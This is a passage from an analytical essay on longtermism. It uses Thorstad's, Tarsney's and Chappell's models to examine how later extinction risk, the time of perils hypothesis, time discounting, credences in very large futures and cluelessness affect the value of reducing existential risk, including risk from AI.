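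This shows that the two policies might leave similar levels of risk, but even a small difference in risk matters greatly to a longtermist. If the cost-benefit policy left the risk 0.01 percentage points higher, the expected loss with 10¹⁴ future people would be ten billion lives, more than the world's present population. Shulman and Thornley's political argument is stronger, since value that no government will pursue can't be gained.

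Longtermism's remaining role is mostly to persuade citizens to fund projects that do little for present people but could matter a great deal later. The main example is a refuge whose occupants could rebuild after a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund such projects to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. If each American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists may try to persuade citizens to give more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to commit to not lobbying, even in private, for more than citizens will support. Otherwise people might reasonably fear what longtermists would do with power.

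### Whether the case needs longtermism at all

The blogger Scott Alexander made the popular version of this argument in a 2022 forum post, *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He wrote that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and that people can want to prevent this without having a view about people in the year 30,000. He thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree in practice. As a possible exception, he considered spending $30 million on a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse. With about seven billion people alive, that chance is worth 7,000 lives, which the best charities could save for the same amount. But he doubted that longtermists were asking for $30 million for such a small chance, since that much money could probably reduce the risk by far more.

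On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion buys a reduction of 10⁻⁵, so a one-in-a-million reduction costs $100 million. That is more than three times Alexander's limit, but they would still recommend it. If the risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the price falls to $10 million, and present lives alone justify the spending, as Alexander argues. His argument works for people who already accept a high risk and a reasonable chance of reducing it, and the higher the risk, the less they need longtermism. A commenter on his post pointed out that the arguments for a high risk are fragile, whereas a longtermist can put the risk from AI at 0.1% over thirty years and still treat it as a priority.

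MacAskill also replied there, agreeing that catastrophic risks would deserve far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he called the practical agreement between the two camps "very fragile". More money for the field, or evidence that AI progress was slowing, could end it.

If we count only present lives and put the risk at 5%, the previous section's rough rule for diminishing returns implies that further spending on AI safety beats bed nets until annual spending reaches about $480 million. If we also count 10¹⁴ future people, the limit rises to $6 trillion. The rule isn't reliable over that range, but the gap between the limits comes directly from the number of people counted. When Jones adds even one future generation the size of the present one, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

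The two sides also disagree about what to fund. For someone who counts only present lives, a catastrophe that kills everyone is hardly worse than one that kills 99%. Imagine a refuge that would keep 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening. It saves 100 present lives in expectation, so if bednets save a life for $4,000, the refuge is worth $400,000. If the survivors would rebuild and 10¹⁴ people would follow, it saves a trillion lives in expectation. Nuclear war, by contrast, gets relatively more priority when only present lives count. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect a longtermist with a fixed budget to move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics.

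Some existential catastrophes could happen without killing anyone alive today. MacAskill's example is a world that succeeds in controlling AI and then uses it to lock in bad values permanently. He thinks this kind of lock-in accounts for a large part of the value the future could lose. Present people might suffer under such a regime, but only for the rest of their lives, so their interests cannot explain why its permanence would be so terrible. Another commenter on Alexander's post noted that longtermists want existential risk to fall and then stay low permanently, while someone concerned only with present lives has little reason to care about the risk after those lives end.

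Counting only present lives can even favour taking the risk of building superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine, and superintelligence might provide one. Suppose that it had a 50% chance of killing everyone at once, but would otherwise give a person with 40 years left 400 years instead. Her life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 200. Bostrom finds that, for existing people, even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". He had put safety far ahead of speed in *Astronomical Waste*, but the two papers count different people. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also warns that it leaves out the perspective of minimising existential risk.

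## Accounting for later extinction risks and for time preference

Preventing a catastrophe this century secures 100 trillion future lives only if people also avoid every catastrophe in the thousands of centuries that follow. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 20% this century and just as high in each later century should expect humanity to last only a few more centuries even if it survives this one.

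### Constant risk

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works this out with a model by Toby Ord and the researcher Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity completes has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of completing the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

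$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now let a project remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century, *v*, and then the same prospect that humanity faced at the start, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Those add up to *v*/*r*, so the project is worth

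$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

When the risk is higher in every century, the project is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

High risk weakens the case for reducing it even more when the reduction is measured in percentage points. An absolute cut of *d* is worth *dv*/*r*, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points does a hundred times as much good if the risk is 0.2% as it does if the risk is 20%. Thorstad concludes that people who stress how much danger we are in weaken their own case that reducing it has astronomical value.

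Despite this result, AI safety can still save far more lives per dollar than bednets. Ord estimates a 10% risk from AI within a total risk of one in six. If there are ten billion lives per century and $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk, it removes 0.6% of the total risk. That is worth 60 million lives, or 6 per $100, compared with 0.025 per $100 for bednets. But the eight billion people alive today account for 0.8 lives per $100, so counting future people multiplies the value by less than eight, compared with 12,500 under the earlier assumption of 10¹⁴ future lives.

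Most of the benefit can still lie in the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill count as everything after the first hundred years. At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, four-fifths of the benefit comes after that point, but nearly 90% of the total comes within the first thousand years.

### Growth, and protection that lasts

Later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people live in them or their lives go better. However value grows, the gain from a project is the added chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives it. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*/*r*. If it grows quadratically, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first, the gain is *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². The journal version of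 Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward*, adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation settling space in every direction at a steady speed. The table gives the value of removing 10% of this century's risk.

| Value of later centuries | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear growth | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
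| Quadratic growth | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic growth | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Faster growth raises every figure, but it also makes the extinction risk matter more. At a 20% risk, even quadratic growth leaves the project worth less than five centuries like the present one, because humanity will probably die out before the valuable centuries arrive. Cubic growth makes it worth more, but only if the expansion starts almost immediately.

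A 20% risk per century can't keep the sum finite if value grows exponentially for ever, with each century worth at least 25% more than the last. That requires growth of only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad thinks indefinite exponential growth is implausible, because world income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and because well-being does not rise in proportion to income. This seems right for the very long run, but it means the objection from high risk also relies on a forecast about growth.

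A project might also lower the risk in later centuries. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth only *Nv*, because the old danger then returns. Removing a fraction *f* of the risk in every century, for ever, is worth

$$\frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{v}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. The value has no upper limit as the cut approaches 100%, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would permanently eliminate existential risk.

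### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high today expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves and then either perish or pass safely through a "time of perils". According to the *time of perils hypothesis*, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

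To model this, let the risk be *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and *s* in every century afterwards. The safe period, once humanity reaches it, is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. A project that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-s)}{s}.$$

The first term is the gain within the dangerous period, which is never more than *fv*. The second is the added chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe period.

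Suppose that extinction risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and 0.01% per century afterwards, and that a project cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The safe period is worth 9,999*v*. If the danger ends with this century, the gain is about 200*v*. If the danger lasts ten centuries, humanity has a 13% chance of surviving the other nine, and the gain falls to 27*v*. With twenty dangerous centuries, the gain is 3*v*.

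| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

With ten billion lives per century, 200*v* is two trillion lives, 2,000 times the gain under constant risk. The gain is this large only if the period of peril is short and the later risk is very low.

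Thorstad's finding about pessimism also reverses when the period of danger is short. If the danger ends with this century, removing a tenth of it is worth more when the risk is higher. If the danger lasts longer, the second term is greatest when *r* equals 1/*N*. With ten dangerous centuries, pessimism therefore strengthens the case up to a risk of about 10% per century and weakens it beyond that.

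The danger could also return after it has passed. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán adds a second dangerous period after the first and finds that this lowers the value of reducing risk now by roughly a fifth to a quarter. An occasional dangerous century therefore weakens the longtermist case far less than permanent danger does. Muñoz Morán also calculates in years instead of centuries. If the risk is 20% over the next hundred years and 0.01% a year after that, halving the risk for just five years is worth about 29 years of the present world, even if humanity's future ends after 10,000 years.

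### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in the 2022 paper, but only finds the arguments for it inconclusive in the journal version. Both versions start from the same puzzle about pessimists, who think that the risk is high because new technology has given us new ways to destroy ourselves. Later technology will presumably be more powerful still, so pessimists need some reason to expect that our ability to control it will grow much faster, since a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction.

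Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much each virtue could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's people ignores 95% of the harm from a global risk if it counts only the harm to its own people. Uniting the world under one decision-maker would therefore make the risk at most twenty times more important to whoever decides, well short of 2,000. Institutions such as commissioners for future generations could make government more patient, but voters may reject any government much more patient than they are.

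Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic mechanism for the hypothesis. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas pessimists mostly fear the technology itself. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord worries that equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to aim them at it. The model also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, which pessimists say they don't do now.

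Space settlement would protect against some dangers, because an asteroid is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. A hostile AI or an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that if nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years would have years of warning. Thorstad accepts that this might eventually work but thinks such a civilisation is many millennia away. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving two millennia is about 1%.

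Stable institutions and protective technology could act sooner. Better disease surveillance might make engineered pandemics easy to contain, and an AI system under reliable control might prevent other dangerous systems from being built. Thorstad sets the AI argument aside as too large for the paper. This is a serious gap, because AI accounts for most of the risk in Ord's estimate, and if people manage the arrival of superintelligence safely, they may not face the same risk again in later centuries. However, an institution strong enough to suppress every threat for a million years would be very hard to remove if it turned out badly.

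In *Against Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects later centuries to be more dangerous, arguing that groups willing to take small risks with everyone's survival will tend to outcompete cautious ones. A technology with a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of destroying humanity could enrich its users for generations before the disaster happened, and stopping them might require a war. But Schwitzgebel conceded in reply to readers that it might be reasonable to assign a 1% chance to risk becoming permanently low, and that this argument alone could not then defeat longtermism.

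### Three corrections to published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to estimates that longtermists have published.

The first mistake is to confuse *cumulative risk*, the chance of a catastrophe at any point over a long time, with the risk in a single period. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. This multiplication is correct only if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For the chance of surviving that long to reach even one in 100 million, the risk in each century has to be about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, so the small reduction in Bostrom's example would require the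 risk per century to fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay that low for ten million centuries.

No generation can achieve a low average extinction risk by itself. If ours runs a one-in-ten risk and the target is an average of one in a million per generation, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to meet the target. Each of them would bear the burden of caution, while most of the benefits would go to its successors.

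The second mistake is to ignore *background risk*, the risk from everything a project doesn't address. Thorstad's example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme to reduce pandemic risk by 1%. On one of their three methods for estimating that risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises 400-fold, to between $7,100 and $20,000, even assuming the programme lowers pandemic risk in every future century. If it works only in this century, the cost rises another fivefold, to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century instead of 20%, that cost falls to between $1,800 and $5,000. Both ranges are far above Thorstad's benchmark for global health, which is about $100 per year of life.

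Background risk lowers the expected number of future lives most in the scenarios with the largest futures. Thorstad recalculates this number for three of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, generously assuming that each region is fully populated from the start.

| Scenario, without digital life | No extinction before the end | Risk 20% per century | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
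| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

A 20% risk lowers the estimate for the Earth scenario by more than three orders of magnitude and the estimate for the Milky Way by more than ten. Greaves and MacAskill can partly answer this, because the 0.1% credence behind their main estimate is already a credence in a world where the risk falls almost to nothing. For them, the table is mainly a reason to ask whether 0.1% is too high.

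The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space can support them. Women now have 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below two for decades. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no catastrophe. At 1.8 children, the total is about 30 billion. Both totals are less than a thousandth of 10¹⁴.

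Religious groups with large families might come to make up most of the population and reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that their fertility is falling too and that their descendants often do not have large families themselves. Cheaper childcare and new fertility treatments could help, though similar advances have not stopped the decline so far. It is hard to be confident in any projection of family size over thousands of years. Digital minds, if people create them, could multiply without having children, and Thorstad accepts that their numbers might come much closer to the physical maximum.

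These corrections overlap, so their orders of magnitude can't simply be added. If only 30 billion people remain to be born, most of them in the next few centuries, accounting for later extinction risks lowers the expected number of future people only a little further.

### Events that cancel the effect of an act

The benefit of an act can end in ways other than extinction. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long we can expect any difference we make to last. A reform may collapse after a century, or someone else might have introduced it soon afterwards anyway. The benefit of preventing extinction ends if a later catastrophe destroys humanity, and preventing extinction matters less if another intelligent species would have taken our place. Tarsney calls these *exogenous nullifying events*, after which the state of the world no longer depends on what we did.

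The model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes yield 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by *p*, and the benefit then continues until the first nullifying event. If such events happen at a rate *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*⁻ʳᵗ, so the expected value is

$$p\int_0^{T}\left[v_E + v_S\,n(t)\right]e^{-rt}\,dt.$$

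Here *v_E* is the yearly value of life on Earth, *v_S* is the yearly value of life around each settled star, *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled, and *T* is the time when the universe can no longer support life. Tarsney sets *v_E* at six billion years of healthy life, about the present level, and *v_S* at 300 million. In the model, settlement begins in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light.

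The estimate of *p* is deliberately low. Suppose that all of humanity's labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

On these figures, reducing existential risk beats public health if nullifying events happen at a rate below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. If humanity never leaves the Earth, the rate has to be below about one in 80 million a year. The threshold is higher with space settlement because the number of settled stars keeps growing. Over part of the range, cutting the rate of nullifying events to a tenth makes the project about 10,000 times more valuable, because the settled region lasts ten times as long and grows a thousand times larger.

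Thorstad thinks that the assumed pace of settlement is too fast. If each colony takes a thousand years to mature before it sends ships to the next star, five light years away, the frontier advances at 0.5% of the speed of light. The threshold then falls from 1.3% to about 0.15% per century.

The cost of reducing risk matters just as much, because a cheap enough project can be worth funding even if later risks are high. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI implies that $1 million lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's *p*. If that reduction lasted through the next thousand years, reducing risk would do more expected good than public health spending, even if civilization never spread beyond Earth, as long as the rate of nullifying events stayed below 0.6% a year.

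Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but probably not fatal. Even a small credence that nullifying events are rare is enough to favour the longtermist project, though the case may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous value. On his model, preventing extinction also does better than changing institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo such changes. The model also suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, since if nullifying events come once every 100,000 years on average, 99% of the expected value arrives within about a million years.

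### Pure time preference

Later risks reduce the expected value of the future because the people in it may never exist. *Pure time preference* gives their well-being less weight even if they certainly will exist, merely because it comes later. It therefore rejects the Temporal Impartiality on which Beckstead's argument relies. The mathematics is the same as for a constant risk. At 1% a year, an endless future at today's level is worth

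$$\int_0^\infty e^{-0.01t}\,dt = 100$$

years of the present. The first century supplies 63% of that, the second 23%, and everything after the first thousand years less than 0.005%. An extinction risk of 63% per century would have the same effect. Thorstad's 20% per century is equivalent to only about 0.22% a year.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future with ten billion lives per century counts for ten billion lives today. With Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk, AI safety is then worth 0.01 lives per $100, less than half as much as bed nets. The two are worth the same at a rate of about 0.4% a year. A huge population can still outweigh the discount if it arrives soon enough. If 10¹⁹ people per century fill the Solar System a thousand years from now, they count for more than 10¹⁴ lives today even at 1% a year, but they count for less than one if they arrive in 5,000 years.

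Economists usually discount future money at a higher rate than this because they also expect future people to be richer. In the standard formula, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, the discount rate is δ + η*g*, where δ is pure time preference, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Only δ lowers the weight of a future person's well-being, and someone who sets it at zero can still discount a dollar that will go to a richer person.

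Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on a weak imagination. Most philosophers agree, according to *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023). Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that the date of a harm matters no more in itself than its distance in miles. They granted that later effects are often less certain and that later people may be richer, but thought we should account for uncertainty and wealth directly, since neither changes at a fixed rate over time.

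Constant discount rates also have strange implications over long periods. Schwitzgebel reports an example of Ord's in which one death in 6,000 years matters much more than a billion deaths in 9,000 years. At 1% a year, it matters about 9,000 times more. A rate that declines over time can soften this result, but a person's ranking of two future benefits may then reverse as the benefits get closer, even if the person learns nothing new. Such a person could pay to swap one benefit for the other and later pay to swap back.

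The philosopher Joseph Heath, who defends a positive rate, argues that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss it and that a zero rate has radical consequences of its own. If every later generation counts fully, a small permanent improvement can justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now, and each generation in turn has the same reason to go without. Cowen and Parfit's answer is to limit how much morality can demand of one generation, without pretending that later suffering matters less. This seems the better diagnosis, since the complaint concerns the burden on the present and would be just as strong if the beneficiaries lived next year. (Partiality to one's contemporaries can also favour the near future, but it rests on special ties, and dates as such do not matter to it.)

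People who reject pure time preference still have to discount future value for the chance of extinction. Schmidt and Barrett note that Cowen thinks the yearly risk is high enough that we should think mainly about people in the next few thousand years. Thorstad similarly points out that opponents of longtermism who find pure time preference hard to defend may not need it if the risk is high and stays high.

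Specialists in discounting are more divided than philosophers. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on the subject. The most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, which 38% accepted, but the median was 0.5% a year and the mean 1.1%. At the median rate, Greaves and MacAskill's AI case is worth 0.02 lives per $100, about the same as bed nets.

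## Assigning probabilities to very large futures

Cutting this century's extinction risk from 20% to 18% is worth 0.1*v* (where *v* is the value of one century) if the risk stays at 20% in every later century, and about 200*v* if it drops to 0.01% after this one. Thorstad finds the evidence for such a drop inconclusive. A reader who agrees still has to decide how probable the drop is, and the claim that longtermism is close to settled depends heavily on that probability.

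### A small credence in a large future

Chappell argues that 1% is plenty. Suppose someone gives 99% credence to constant risk and 1% to a time of perils that ends with this century. The project is then worth

$$0.99 \times 0.1v + 0.01 \times 200v \approx 2.1v,$$

which is 21 times its value on the model she thinks almost certainly correct. Chappell's complaint is that critics tend to pick the most plausible model and work out the expected value from that one alone. But, as with the counts of future lives, an unlikely high-stakes model can supply nearly all of the expected value. To rule out high stakes, a critic would have to show that the scenario most favourable to longtermism is vanishingly unlikely. Chappell adds a point from a 2010 paper by Ord and colleagues: when an argument puts the probability of some catastrophe at a tiny figure, the chance that the argument itself is flawed may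 be far larger than that figure.

But the result depends on how much credence we give to risk falling later, and on how low it falls. The table shows the project's expected value when all the remaining credence goes to risk staying constant.

| Credence in the time of perils | Later risk 10⁻⁴ per century | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1*v* | 200*v* | 20,000*v* |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.12*v* | 2.1*v* | 200*v* |
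| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1*v* | 0.12*v* | 2.1*v* |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.12*v* |

At a credence of one in 10,000, the time of perils model adds almost nothing to the project's expected value if the later risk is 10⁻⁴ per century. If the later risk is 10⁻⁸, the project is worth 2 million *v* on that model, so the same credence adds 200*v*. But the 10⁻⁸ column also assumes that humanity can survive beyond the Earth, since at that risk it would last ten billion years on average, ten times as long as the Earth stays habitable. If people never leave the Earth, the 2 million *v* shrinks to about 190,000*v*.

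Chappell's rule can also raise the expected value of projects that have nothing to do with extinction. One of Chappell's examples comes from the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who note that in standard population models, losing the same proportion of people and of capital makes the population permanently smaller. Saving a life and adding the capital to go with it might then make the population permanently larger, and on some very simplified assumptions this could do more good than standard work on extinction risk. So anyone who takes every credible high-stakes model into account may find that malaria nets, combined with some investment, have enormous expected value too. Greaves and MacAskill leave such knock-on effects out of their benchmark. The far future would still matter most, but it would be much less clear which project would improve it most.

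### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad argues on his blog, Reflective Altruism, that longtermists give a doubtful hypothesis enough probability to matter without offering new evidence for it. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit".

Thorstad first objects that anyone can invent high-stakes hypotheses. Pascal's Wager holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God makes it rational to believe, and critics have long answered that some other god might punish believers instead. Thorstad adds the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and the "time of Carol", in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. He argues that we should reject these hypotheses because they are implausible, not because we can invent a benevolent counterpart to Carol. But if we judge hypotheses by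 their plausibility, we must judge the time of perils the same way.

Thorstad's second objection is that very high values require a hypothesis that combines four strong claims: existential risk is 10–20% this century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low without exception for a million or even a billion years. Estimates of astronomical value usually add ambitious assumptions about population and welfare. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that the conjunction deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. Because the probabilities of incompatible hypotheses can't total more than 100%, most strong claims about the distant future must be very improbable, so he treats a tiny probability as the default.

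Chappell replied in the comments that the carol scenarios are far less credible than the time of perils, and that the original post had already made an exception for cases where an opposite possibility cancels the first. The 1% figure was an illustration for readers with roughly similar priors. Chappell was explaining how expected value works, in response to a paper that did not call the probability of the time of perils negligible.

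Chappell is right about the published paper, because a claim that is probably false can still have a probability of 1%, or 30%. Thorstad is right that nothing in Chappell's post supports 1% in particular. Another commenter thought the real dispute was whether the credence is very low, and would have sided with Chappell if "very low" meant below about one in 10,000. That threshold is close to the point in the table's first column where the time of perils stops making much difference.

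If the first of the four claims has a probability of 50%, and each of the others has a probability of 20% given the ones before it, the conjunction has a probability of 0.4% and the project is worth 0.9*v*. If each conditional probability is instead 10%, the conjunction has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the project is worth 0.12*v*. For the conjunction to have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the geometric mean of the four probabilities would have to be about 1 in 5,600, even with each claim conditional on the ones before it. That looks far too low, since many pessimists already accept the first claim, and the second and third overlap.

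Thorstad's point about rival hypotheses is weaker than it looks. The time of carols is one detailed story among many, whereas "existential risk will eventually become very low" is a broad claim, which would be true if protective technology, stable institutions or the distance between stars reduced the risk enough. A long list of rivals doesn't make a broad claim improbable, because anyone can lengthen the list by describing the rivals in more detail. But we shouldn't assign a broad claim a substantial probability without supporting evidence either.

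### How fast the probability has to fall

Along the table's diagonal, the project is always worth 2.1*v*. If someone's credence drops a hundredfold whenever the later risk does, larger futures don't increase the project's expected value. To keep that value low, a critic needs probability to keep falling at least this fast, however large the future.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that nobody can be sure that probability falls faster than the size of the future grows. Any credence that it falls more slowly makes the largest futures matter again in the calculation. With a 0.01% chance that 10⁵² happy people could exist, lowering extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰ saves 10²⁸ lives in expectation, or 10²⁶ after dividing by a hundred to allow for later dangers. A commenter, Arepo, objects that in ordinary life the expected payoff often shrinks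 as the promised reward grows, and sees no reason for this to stop at astronomical sums. Arepo also questions the blogger's further claim that the expected value is infinite. If one act has infinite expected value because it leaves some chance of an infinite future, so does every alternative that leaves some such chance, and infinite value is then no reason to prefer one of them to another.

A better argument for the longtermist side came out of the comments on Chappell's post, starting with an objection from a reader, tobycrisford. Giving the time of perils a probability of 10⁻²⁰ sounds absurdly overconfident, but when the question is the chance of extinction in the fiftieth century, if humanity gets that far, the person who believes in the time of perils is the one who has to give a tiny number. Chappell suggested a risk of 1 in 1,000 in the fiftieth century, halving every century after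 that. tobycrisford pointed out that this makes the risk about 10⁻¹⁸ by the hundredth.

The same reader then withdrew the objection, having noticed that the risk can fall much more slowly. Suppose that humanity survives this century and that the risk in century *n* is 1/*n* from then on. The chance of surviving through century *N* is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \dots \times \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

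The expected number of centuries is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. This result doesn't require an absurdly low risk in any century. The risk in the thousandth century is still 1 in 1,000.

"No upper limit" promises more than it delivers here, because the sum grows extremely slowly. Over the billion years that the Earth stays habitable it reaches only about 17 centuries. The starting level matters a great deal, though. If the risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next and 0.2/*n* in century *n*, humanity can expect about 430,000 centuries within the same billion years and has a 3% chance of surviving all of them. Cutting this century's risk to 18% is then worth about 11,000*v*. (If the risk is *c*/*n* with *c* above 1, the expected number of centuries is finite.)

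It also matters why the risk falls. tobycrisford doubted that it could stay far above 1/*n* because surviving *n* centuries is evidence that the risk per century is low. That is sound, but it doesn't require anything to become safer. Suppose that the risk is the same in every century but its level is unknown, with every level from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then 1/(*N* + 1), and the expected lifespan is again infinite. Yet Thorstad showed that removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* at any constant level, so it is worth 0.1*v* on average too. The infinite expected lifespan doesn't raise this value because the reduction is most likely to save humanity in the worlds where humanity would soon die out anyway. The 1/*n* argument therefore helps longtermists only if the risk itself declines.

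### Whether we can tell help from harm

So far we have assumed that the project lowers the risk. *Cluelessness* is the worry that we have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad, even in expectation.

The simplest form of the cluelessness problem starts from trivial choices. Going shopping today may delay a stranger by a minute, change which child that stranger later conceives, and so change who lives centuries from now. We can't predict these effects. Greaves and MacAskill think they cancel out in expectation, since we have no more reason to expect a saint than a tyrant from either choice. They think funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect. It might backfire, but they find it too pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to help than to harm.

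In *Longtermist Myopia*, a chapter in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues, Amanda Askell and Sven Neth argue that people who care about the future as much as the present still have reasons to decide by near-term consequences. One reason is *epistemic diffusion*, in which effects become harder to predict with time until we are completely clueless about them. Another is that optimists about existential risk should expect humanity to survive without our help, while pessimists face Thorstad's objection about later risks. The forum post *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* lists two more of their reasons, moral uncertainty and the tendency of effects to wash out.

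Chappell gives the same answer to epistemic diffusion as to constant risk. We might put half our credence on a model where we know nothing about the far future, so that an act's expected value is zero, and half on a model where the act is worth 2*v*. The possibility of cluelessness then only halves the act's expected value, from 2*v* to *v*.

This works if being clueless means having an expected value of exactly zero. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni replied in the comments that the more serious kind of cluelessness involves *imprecise credences*, where a person's evidence supports a range of probabilities and gives no reason to pick one. If the clueless model allows any value from −100*v* to 100*v*, averaging it with 2*v* gives a range from −49*v* to 51*v*, which still includes zero. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that we should then prefer one act to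 another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability distribution in the set. A small consideration in an act's favour is rarely enough to meet that condition. For example, suppose someone can't say whether a pause in AI development would make extinction more or less likely. Learning that an open letter for a pause has gained 6,000 signatures on top of 34,000 should not settle the question for them, although it would if their credences were exactly balanced.

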